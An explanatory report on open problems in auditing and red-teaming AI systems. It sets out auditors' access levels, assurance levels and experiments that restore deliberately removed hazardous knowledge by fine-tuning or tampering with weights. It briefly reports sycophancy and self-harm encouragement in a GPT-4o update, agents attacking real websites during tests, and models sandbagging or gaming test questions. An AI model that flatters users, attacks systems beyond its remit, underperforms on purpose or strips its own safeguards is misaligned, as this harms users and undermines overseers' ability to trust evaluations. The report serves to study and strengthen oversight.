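# Auditing and red-teaming AI systems, including models with open weights: the open problems

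## What AI audits and red-teaming are, and what open weights change

An AI audit is a structured assessment of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against stated claims or standards. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a system fail, for example by coaxing a chatbot into giving instructions for making a weapon. AI companies, their contractors, government institutes and independent researchers all do this work. The results are often meant for people who cannot examine the system themselves, such as customers, insurers and regulators.

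Outsiders did not always need special access to evaluate AI models. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, note that academics have mostly evaluated models whose parameters, data and methods were openly available. Several developers of the most capable systems now keep most of those details private, and they stand to gain from favorable evaluations. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, liken self-assessment to companies "checking their own homework" and want outsiders with access to confidential information to verify safety claims. Other developers publish the model itself for anyone to download, which gives outsiders much of the access they otherwise lack but means the developer loses most of its control over what people do with the model.

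### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A large language model continues whatever text it receives, one small piece at a time. It computes each piece mostly by doing arithmetic on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts these numbers over trillions of pieces of text until the model produces good continuations. The final weights are saved as a file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models the company released for download in August 2025, has about 117 billion parameters, takes up 61 gibibytes and fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Anyone who has the file and such a processor can run the model without OpenAI's help or knowledge.

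A model of this kind is "open-weight". People often say "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most such releases leave out the training data and the training code. (Their framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes open-weight models.)

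Fine-tuning continues training from finished weights, using a smaller, more specific set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some of them. A hospital could use it to adapt a model to medical records. Other people can use it to remove the refusals, and fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens them by accident.

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour. Some safeguards are built into the model's weights through training, such as refusal training and, in a sense, the filtering of training data. OpenAI, for example, filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the text it used to train gpt-oss. Other safeguards run outside the model on the developer's servers, such as filters that block dangerous questions or answers and software that monitors accounts for abuse.

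### The model, the system and the organisation

A commercial chatbot is a system made up of a model, standing instructions, filters, monitoring and tools such as web search. Staff at the organisation behind it decide what to train, when to release it and who may access the weights.

Findings about one of these do not automatically apply to another. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot a thousand dangerous requests and it refuses them all. The refusals might come from the model, or from a filter in front of a model that would have complied. An auditor who can only send queries and read replies cannot study the two separately, as Casper and colleagues observe. The difference matters when someone runs the model without the filter, which employees may do inside the company and anyone can do with an open-weight model.

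Brundage and colleagues call treating one component as the whole an "abstraction error". To avoid it, they propose auditing the entire company, including its information security, its safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. OpenAI distinguished the component from the whole when it called its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than its usual "system card", because other people would build the systems.

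### Evaluation, red-teaming and audit in one case

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean measuring or characterising some property of a model, system or organisation, and "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true. In an audit, which can draw on both, a qualified party examines activities, records, technology and claims, then gives assurance that the information is accurate or that the company meets the applicable standards.

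The release of gpt-oss-120b shows the difference in practice. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy, sets thresholds for "High" capability in three areas: biology and chemistry, cyber operations, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI staff first ran an evaluation, testing the model in the form they meant to release, and found it below the thresholds in all three areas.

They then tested what an attacker could turn the model into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards success, while giving it access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises called capture-the-flag challenges. The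 exercise counts as red-teaming because the testers played the adversary, although it ended in measurements like any other evaluation. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the High threshold, and this result contributed to the decision to release the original model.

OpenAI wrote the thresholds and ran these tests, and its own Safety Advisory Group reviewed them. Outside experts commented on the fine-tuning method, and the model card lists the recommendations OpenAI adopted and those it did not. An auditor would then examine the claim that the model stays below the High threshold, assess whether that threshold is sensible, check the training records to see how much effort went into the simulated attack, repeat some of the tests and sign a conclusion.

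The gpt-oss model card concludes that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss may marginally increase them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) summarises the same study as finding that release could add new biorisk capabilities. All three can be right about the scores, but they differ over how large an increase must be before it counts. Further testing will not settle that, though a standard written down beforehand might.

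People use these terms more loosely than these definitions suggest. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats an audit as a formalised evaluation process that uses a particular procedure, such as a benchmark, a red-teaming exercise or an uplift study (an experiment on how much an AI system helps people with a task). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that people sometimes say "evaluation" when they mean only benchmarks, which give every model the same fixed set of inputs. It distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarks because red-teaming testers adapt to what the system does.

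Automated attacks have become common, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that they blur the line between red-teaming and safety benchmarking. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red-teaming, and reports a concern that some of it is done more for show than to reduce risk. A company's claim that it "red-teamed" its model therefore tells readers little unless the company also states who attacked what, by which means and for how long.

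### First, second and third parties

It also matters who does the testing. The first party is the developer. A second party works for the developer or has a business relationship with it, as a consultancy does. A third party is independent. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), which deals with audits around the EU's AI Act, defines a third-party auditor strictly as one that has no contract with the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which deals with reporting flaws in AI systems, treats the three as points on a spectrum. It says that testing at the independent end adds far more potential testers, a wider range of expertise, freedom from conflicts of interest, and speed when a new problem appears. It also criticizes policy discussion for often considering only in-house teams and contractors.

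The strict definition of a third party is hard to reconcile with the access that a thorough audit needs. An outsider who reads confidential records will normally have signed an agreement, and the developer may well be paying. Brundage and colleagues call for third-party audits, but their auditors would work under terms of engagement with the company they examine, and the paper has an appendix on the risks of letting that company pay. Many of these auditors would be second parties under the 2024 definition. Knowing whether the developer can influence what an auditor examines and publishes is more useful than knowing which label applies.

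There is some evidence that outside testing changes products. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety issues that the developers then addressed. Those developers had agreed to the tests, so the cases provide little evidence about companies that would refuse.

### Four papers on the open problems

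Much of what researchers have written about the unsolved parts of auditing comes together in four papers, each with more than twenty authors.

The earliest paper, by Casper and colleagues in 2024, sorts auditors' access into black-box (seeing outputs only), grey-box (some internal values) and white-box (full access to the weights and the ability to fine-tune). It adds "outside-the-box" access to documents, data, code and internal test results, and describes which auditing techniques each kind permits. At the time, outside auditors of leading closed systems had worked mainly with black-box access, as far as was publicly known. The paper also discusses technical, physical and legal arrangements that would let auditors see more without leaking the developer's secrets.

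*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) has a wider scope, covering all technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. It sorts the open problems by six capacities and four targets. The capacities are assessment, access, verification, security, operationalisation (turning principles into procedures) and ecosystem monitoring. The targets are data, computing hardware, models and algorithms, and deployment. For example, a method for proving what data went into a model without revealing the data would fall under verification of data. The paper describes the assessment of some targets as still "more an art than a science" and warns that many of the tools it lists are speculative.

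Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose audits of frontier developers, meaning those whose systems are at most a year behind the state of the art. The audits would cover misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The paper also proposes AI Assurance Levels, a four-level scale for how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

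That proposal deliberately excludes open-weight models, on the grounds that only part of it applies to them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) covers these models. It describes sixteen problems in five groups: selecting training data, training models to resist tampering (changes to their weights or internal activations), testing models under tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing them after release. The paper sets aside governance and company procedure, which are central to the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, so neither paper describes an audit of a company that releases open weights.

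These four papers survey problems and make proposals more than they report measurements. They are also not independent, because Stephen Casper is an author of all four and several other people wrote more than one. Where the papers agree, for instance on the value of deeper access, that agreement comes from a connected group of researchers. The governance survey and the auditing proposal also state that most of their authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

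### What changes when the weights are open

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, as Tse and colleagues note, but it cannot undo the release.

In the open-weight paper, Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. OpenAI has no way to do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million monthly downloads from the hosting site Hugging Face when the paper was written. If evaluators had found a comparable fault in it, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but nobody would have had to install it.

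A developer can release a filter with a model's weights, but users can choose not to run it. They can also fine-tune the model until the refusals disappear and share the altered copy. The developer cannot see who is using the model or for what, suspend an account, or trace a harmful output back to a person.

Auditors, however, gain a great deal from open weights. Anyone with enough hardware has white-box access without the developer's invitation. Red teams can work with the same public tools as real attackers, which Tse and colleagues count among the main benefits of openness. Released weights also stay fixed, so a second team can test them a year later and check the first team's result, whereas a closed product may have changed within weeks of the audit.

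Even when a model's weights are open, the developer usually keeps the training data, the code and the internal test results. Outsiders also cannot learn from the weights how the company made its safety decisions. The largest models need hardware that many researchers lack. According to Casper and colleagues, some major open-weight developers do not consistently protect good-faith testers from legal action, and some impose terms or technical obstacles that hinder tests of their safeguards.

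By contrast, the developer of a closed model can patch it, withdraw it, monitor its use and bar abusive customers, while outsiders see only what the developer shows them. Developers decide who gets access and in what form, according to the review of earlier work in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), and researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their access or receiving legal threats. Developers that do let auditors in typically negotiate each contract individually, and the public rarely sees the terms.

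The contrast between open and closed models has exceptions. Adversarial prompts work against both. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models through an online service, and researchers have used such services to undo safeguards. A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with a small group, and can stop before releasing it to everyone.

Fully releasing a model's weights changes the timing of an audit most. A serious finding about a closed model is useful at any time because the owner can act on it. For an open-weight model, a finding can prevent the weights from spreading only if it comes before release, and the tests have to cover versions of the model that don't exist yet.

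## Deciding what to audit and how sure the answer must be

Before testing anything, an auditor must decide which claim to test, which system the claim covers and how confident they need to be in the answer. These choices largely determine what the audit costs and how far anyone can rely on it.

### Turning a worry into a claim

Many people worry that a chatbot could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, so a developer might claim that "this system does not help a novice make a pathogen". Nobody can test that claim as worded, because it leaves open who counts as a novice, what counts as help and which system it refers to.

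A threat model settles some of this by describing who might cause the harm, what skills, money and time they have, and which steps lead from the AI system to the harm. Here it might describe a person with no laboratory training, a small budget and several months to work. A threat model built around a trained virologist would require different tests, which might give a different answer about the same chatbot. Auditors also need a baseline for "help", such as what the same person could achieve with textbooks and a search engine.

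The auditor then chooses a unit of analysis, which is what the finding is about. It could be the bare model, the public chatbot with its filters, a version with weaker filters for approved biologists, or everything the company runs. Finally, the finding needs validity conditions. Brundage and colleagues want every certification to state the model version, the safety configuration, how people access the system, and which changes would require a new evaluation.

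The developer's claim might then become: "People without laboratory training who use version 3 of the public chatbot, with its filters as configured on 1 October, get no further on a set of harmless stand-in tasks than similar people with a search engine." An experiment could disprove this claim, but the claim is much narrower than the original worry and does not cover version 4. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that test results are informative about other settings.

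Whoever words the claim can make it easy to pass. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors choose their own metrics and criteria instead of confirming the company's, and write them down before any results come in. They also report that companies and evaluators usually don't publish substantive threat models. Some companies withhold details of their chemical and biological threat models because an attacker could use them. The secrecy is reasonable, but it means readers of a published result often cannot tell which attacker the testers had in mind.

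### Which risks to cover

The four categories of risk that Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover are broad:

- Intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud, weapons development and sexual abuse imagery.
- Unintended system behaviour, such as an AI agent permanently deleting critical files. The category includes systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend or resist human control.
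- Information security, including theft of model weights or customer data and sabotage of the models themselves.
- Emergent social phenomena, which arise from the way people and AI systems interact. Examples are emotional dependence on a chatbot and chatbots that facilitate self-harm.

They checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms. The categories covered every entry except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that did little harm, such as invented citations in a textbook. This is decent evidence that the list fits past incidents, but it can't show whether the list fits harms that haven't happened yet. The list deliberately leaves out slow structural changes, such as the loss of human skills and disruption of the economy.

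Existing rules cover the categories unevenly. In the same paper's comparison, company policies, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all fully include information security. The two state laws do not include emergent social phenomena at all, so an auditor who checked a company only against those laws would have no reason to ask about emotional dependence.

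### Four ways to be right about a part and wrong about the whole

Brundage and colleagues describe four forms of the abstraction error, in which a correct finding about one component misleads people about the whole company.

Portfolio blindness means auditing a developer's most visible or best-behaved system and treating it as typical of the others. A developer may run dozens of models, including research versions, previews for business partners and internal tools with broad permissions. The public chatbot might refuse every question about pathogens while a partner's preview version answers them.

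Configuration drift occurs when the system changes after an audit and the finding no longer applies. The model's weights can stay the same while the company adds a search tool, relaxes a filter or sends some users' questions to a different model. Any of these changes could affect how much help a novice gets. The same problem arises when an auditor tests a trial configuration that never matched the public one.

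A system can also be unsafe even when its parts are safe. A model may refuse a dangerous request in a single conversation, yet contribute to the same result when software splits the work into innocent-looking steps and gives the model tools to carry them out. Conversely, strong controls around a worrying model may keep the risk low.

The last error is to protect some routes to a model much better than others. A company might protect its public service well, with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring, but store the weights on poorly protected internal servers. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

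Their remedy is for lead auditors to examine models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. Hardware matters because unaccounted-for computing power may have gone into an undisclosed training run. Governance covers who makes which decisions and under what pressure, which helps an auditor judge how far to trust the company's documents.

### Four levels of assurance

Looking at everything in depth would be slow and expensive, which is why Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL). A high level does not mean that the company is safe, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are poor. (Access Levels, a separate scale, rate what an evaluator receives.)

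| Level | Time | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, through its programming interface, in several versions and with some filters off; a few internal documents; key staff | Most of the company's statements, including that practice matches the documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | One or more systems, with some internal values visible and all safeguards removable; samples of logs, training data and computing records; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
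| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any model, process or decision, with full access to weights and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above plus the hardware itself, with several independent teams and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade checks or break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

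Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the cost estimates. The big step is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at the two lower levels can find mistakes and sloppiness but would probably miss deliberate fraud, which the two upper levels are designed to catch. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count the nonprofit evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits, but concede that standards in some other fields would not recognise AAL-1 work as an audit.

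When the proposal appeared in January 2026, its authors considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, for three connected reasons.

One problem is completeness. To rule out deception, auditors must know that the company has left out nothing important. This is hard because small acts can have large consequences. An employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors could look for gaps by accounting for all the company's computing power, and rewards for whistleblowers could help reveal omissions, but neither method is ready to give auditors that much confidence.

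Secrecy is another obstacle, because the evidence that would convince a sceptic is often what the company most needs to protect. Cryptographic tools such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, may eventually help, but these proofs still require too much computation for practical use at scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried using special hardware to keep the model secret from the tester and the test secret from the developer, but only on small systems outside production.

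Auditors would also need to know immediately when something changes, but the tools for detecting changes without leaking secrets are immature. Brundage and colleagues suggested that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, though they marked both dates as uncertain.

### The pathogen claim at AAL-1 and AAL-2

Suppose a developer hires an auditor for a three-week AAL-1 audit of the claim about novices and pathogens. She queries several versions of the model through its API, reads the reasoning they produce before answering, and switches off the filters. She tests the model on her own unpublished biology questions, tries prompts meant to get around its refusals, reads a summary of the safeguards, and interviews a few key staff.

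If she finds nothing alarming, she can report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system gives a novice meaningful help. That is a weaker claim than saying it gives none, because a more skilled tester might have drawn out better answers, and the public chatbot might run a different version from the one she received. If the company told her that its own tests came out well, she mostly had to believe it.

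At AAL-2 she has months and can check much of this. The company gives her its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and she verifies most or all of its steps. She repeats a sample of the company's biology tests and reads the logs to see whether staff ran many tests and reported only the reassuring ones. She tests the model with every safeguard removed. She examines some of the model's internal values for signs that it performed badly on purpose. She checks whether statistical patterns in the public chatbot's answers match those of the model she tested. She also reads the release checklist and asks staff whether anyone overrode it.

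She can now report that she reproduced the company's results, that the public model is the one she examined, and that the company followed its own release rules. She still cannot draw conclusions about a partner's version she never sampled or a training run the company hid.

The methods that Brundage and colleagues list for both levels are tests of the system and reviews of records and staff practice, but the claim is about what novices can do. For direct evidence, the auditor would need an experiment with human participants, either her own or one whose raw data she could inspect. Without one, she must rely on expert judgement to infer from a model's test scores whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory, however long the audit lasts.

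### What evaluators cover in practice

As of December 2025, outside assessments of leading AI systems focused on what models can do and, increasingly, on tendencies such as deceiving users. Brundage and colleagues found comparatively little work on companies' safety culture, risk governance or controls such as account monitoring.

A larger study of different subjects, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by third parties. It scored each on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant the source reported nothing on the subject, and a score of 3 meant it gave enough detail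 for readers to understand the evaluation properly.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers gathered their sources. They counted a developer's report even when it didn't cover a subject, but for third-party work they searched for peer-reviewed papers that evaluated those subjects. This problem doesn't affect the comparisons among developers or over time. In their release reports, Google averaged 1.30, OpenAI 0.74, Anthropic 0.51 and xAI 0. Reporting on environmental costs fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023. Meta reported its bias evaluations in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

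The researchers also interviewed ten people at companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said companies report nothing about the environment because it "has become a touchy subject". Another said developers often run evaluations only when they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulation. Outsiders can fill some of these gaps by testing models for bias themselves, but they cannot determine a data centre's energy use or a moderator's wages from a model's answers. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned the labour behind data and moderation.

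Reuel and colleagues scored how much developers and outsiders reported, but did not judge the quality of the evaluations. They also left out joint assessments with bodies such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, which cover other risks such as biosecurity, so the low scores are not evidence that developers neglect those risks. The four categories that Brundage and colleagues propose do not include environmental impacts or labour conditions, so a company could pass an audit of all four without disclosing anything about either.

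### Snapshots and continuous assessment

Most outside assessments of AI examine a system at a single point in time. Companies often update their systems afterwards without giving evaluators access to reassess the risks, so a published finding can describe a version that is no longer in use.

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a system as often as its rate of change requires. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for filters, settings and other things that can change daily. A certificate would automatically become invalid when one of its conditions no longer held.

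It is hard to decide which changes to an AI system should suspend its audit certificate. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be before it matters, but there is no agreed threshold for changes in an AI model's behaviour. If every adjustment to a filter suspends the certificate, the certificate will rarely be valid, but a loose rule would let many small changes add up to a different system that is still certified.

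A newer proposal would keep independent evaluators inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, recommends that they assess the company continuously, with access close to an employee's, and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. They would begin with how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models behave as intended. Starting there is narrower than auditing the whole company and probably more practical.

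### Is the whole company the right unit?

The abstraction errors are the main argument for auditing whole companies, and events in 2026 strengthened it. Jefferson Public Radio reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that AI agents attacked real business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability. An auditor who examined only finished products could have missed the problem, because the harm came from testing the agents rather than from customers using a product. GovAI argues more generally that the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally.

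Auditing a whole company is expensive, but the more serious objection is that the goal is vague. An auditor can define fairly precisely what it means for a chatbot to refuse a set of questions. Defining what makes a company "safe" is much harder, and there is no accepted method for combining findings about filters, servers and staff meetings into one verdict. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this needs research and that there are no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for such audits. Existing laws help little because they mostly require companies to have safety policies but set no standard for what the policies must achieve. Anka Reuel, the Stanford researcher who co-led the social-impacts study, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds more sources of variation to the result. Including a whole organisation would presumably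 add still more.

Vague standards also leave room for lenient auditors. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the AI policy researcher Keller Scholl argues that competing auditors will put speed and cost ahead of safety. He compares them with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked one agency's judgement could go to a more compliant competitor. Scholl is criticizing a plan for government-licensed verifiers, but his argument is even stronger where nobody has agreed what counts as a pass. A group of experts is due to report in November 2026 on whether California should set standards for an adequate AI audit.

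There is a stronger case for looking across the whole company than for giving it a single grade. An auditor can examine any part of the company but report on specific claims, for example that nobody outside a named team can copy the weights, or that the company tested every model before staff began using it. Each claim can have its own assurance level and expiry conditions. Another auditor could then check each claim, though the report would lack the overall verdict that an insurer or a minister might like.

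### A company audit when strangers run the model

An auditor can still examine the decisions of a company that publishes its models' weights. She can ask what data it filtered out, whether it tested fine-tuned versions before release, who had the power to stop the release and how well it protects its unpublished models. Confirming that the released model is the one she tested is easier than with a closed model, because anyone can compare the digital fingerprints of the two files.

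The other validity conditions mostly no longer apply, because every user chooses their own safeguards and can alter the model. A useful claim about pathogens would have to cover the altered copies too, for example that a novice gets no meaningful help from the model even after someone with a stated budget and level of skill has fine-tuned it. That is harder to establish than the claim about a public chatbot.

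Some claims have to be checked with organisations other than the model's developer. A hospital that runs an open model with its own filters and patient records has built a new system, and only the hospital can show an auditor how it works. Brundage and colleagues leave such organisations out of their proposal too, but an auditor could still assess the hospital against rules for medical software. A person running the same model on a home computer has no safety policy, release checklist or staff for an auditor to examine.

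## What each level of access lets an auditor test

The auditor in the earlier example wants to know whether a chatbot gives novices meaningful help with pathogens. How much she can find out depends on what the developer lets her see and do. In their 2024 paper on black-box access, Casper and colleagues match each kind of access to the tests it permits:

| Access | What the auditor receives | Tests that become possible |
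|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to her queries | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated searches that use only the replies, attacks borrowed from other models |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, often the probabilities of possible next words | Automated searches guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | The right to run any analysis on the model, but not to copy it | Attacks guided by gradients, changes to activations, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning |
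| White-box | The whole model | The same tests, on a copy of her own if she wants one |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, data, code, internal test results | Reviews of methods and data, tests aimed at gaps in the developer's own |

Each of the first four kinds of access also allows the tests in the rows above it. Outside-the-box access is separate, and an auditor can have it along with any of the others.

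### Black-box access

With black-box access, an auditor can run a fixed set of questions, write prompts by hand to trick the model, or use a program that varies a prompt and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to complying. She can also develop an attack on an open-weight model, whose internals she can see, then try it on the closed model. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

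Some black-box access gives auditors much more than the public gets. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts access as black-box even when evaluators can switch off the filters, read the model's reasoning, and query a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse. This access lets an auditor estimate what the model could do if its safeguards failed. An auditor testing the public product cannot tell so easily whether the model is unable to do a task or is refusing to, and usage limits may stop her from asking enough questions for a statistically meaningful result.

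An auditor who tests a model by asking it questions finds only the failures that those questions trigger. She cannot try every prompt, because there are vastly more 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe, as Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (tokens are the pieces into which language models split text). The worst behaviour she finds is therefore a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

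Random sampling lets an auditor put an upper bound on how often a model fails in ordinary use. If the model fails on a fraction p of the questions people normally ask, the chance that n randomly chosen questions all miss the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who sees no failures needs about 3/p questions to be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, which means about 30,000 questions for a rate of one in 10,000. The calculation doesn't cover attackers, who don't choose their questions at random, or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

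Black-box results can also mislead. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing anything else. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't solve this. Casper and colleagues note that language models' explanations tend not to match how the models reached their answers.

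### Grey-box access

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it chooses one. If the interface reports these probabilities for text that the auditor supplies, she can calculate how likely the model is to give a particular dangerous answer by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If the model would give that answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor who ran a thousand ordinary queries would miss it about nine times out of ten, but she could calculate its probability by submitting the text of the answer once.

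Each probability calculation covers only one wording, and people can phrase the same dangerous instruction in many ways. Probabilities still give steadier estimates from fewer queries, which helps an evaluator who has only a few days.

The term "grey-box" covers many different arrangements. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data in grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues' table allows fine-tuning only with de facto white-box access or higher. Two auditors could both report grey-box access when only one had been able to retrain the model, so readers need a list of what each auditor could do.

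### White-box access, with and without a copy

White-box access adds gradients, which measure how much a slight change to any one input number would change the result. An attacker might use them to raise the probability that the model begins a harmful answer. Gradient attacks work very well on image systems, because a program can change a pixel by a tiny amount. A program can't change a word that way, so attacks on language models use gradients to shortlist promising word substitutions and then test them. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that no human tester would think of.

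The auditor can also alter the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text, without changing the prompt. Some failures are easier to find this way than by searching through prompts. Fine-tuning lets her check whether the model still has a capability that the developer tried to train away.

Access to a model's activations can sometimes give an auditor evidence that the model doesn't do something, which queries rarely can. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot tailors its answers to a user's politics. With queries alone, she can only look for a slant in the answers. White-box access also lets her train a simple program to guess from the activations whether the user has said they are conservative or liberal. If the program can't tell, the chatbot probably isn't using that information.

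Auditors who can access a model's activations can still reach wrong conclusions. Methods for interpreting activations are imperfect, and nobody has scaled up the thorough analyses of how small networks perform simple tasks. An auditor who changes activations directly may also produce failures that no prompt could cause, which would make a closed model look more dangerous to its users than it is.

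An auditor can do almost all of this without possessing the weights. With what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, she sends her analysis to the developer, whose servers run it on the real model and return the results. She loses only the ability to copy the model. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

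### How deeper access changes a finding

The best evidence that access changes results comes from experiments on open models. Che and colleagues applied eight methods of "unlearning", which is training intended to remove specific knowledge, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They targeted biology knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published by other researchers, making 65 models in all.

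They then tried to bring the knowledge back with eleven attacks. Five searched for prompts, and six tampered with the model by changing its weights or activations. They measured success with a multiple-choice biology test on which guessing scores about 25%. The results below are for the best version from four of the eight methods:

| Unlearning method | Score before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
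|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An auditor who could only search for prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had worked almost perfectly, while one who could tamper with the same model would have recovered nearly all the lost knowledge. The comparison favors black-box testing, because two of the five prompt attacks used gradients, which a black-box auditor would not have. Tamper attack resistance held up best, but the model then had trouble writing fluently, so it had lost much more than its knowledge of hazardous biology.

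The fine-tuning attacks also needed little training. None used more than 16 steps or 128 examples, and a single step raised the score by over 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Some attacks used biology papers, which might have taught the models new facts as well as uncovering old ones. But so few examples are unlikely to account for gains of 40 points, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

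These results matter directly for open-weight models, but the researchers also wanted to know whether tampering could warn auditors of closed models about prompts that nobody has discovered yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own prompt attacks, which it had kept secret from the researchers who built the defences. Fine-tuning did at least as well as those attacks on 60 of the 65 models.

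Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what a clever prompt might achieve, but five exceptions in 65 mean it is not a guaranteed upper limit. It can also overstate the danger with a closed model, because its users may never find a prompt that works as well. An auditor should report the scores from both kinds of attack. All the models were derived from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently. A parallel experiment on nine models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply, suggested the same pattern, but nine models were too few to show whether tampering reliably predicts the success of prompt attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected many tampering attacks and defences in one toolkit, which should make wider tests easier.

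### Outside-the-box access

Some problems are easier to find in a developer's records than in its model. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful content and child abuse material that others had overlooked. Training records can also show whether a test's questions were in the training data, in which case a high score may reflect memorization. If an auditor receives the developer's internal results, she can focus on what the developer did not test. The developer's fine-tuning code and settings could save her weeks of work.

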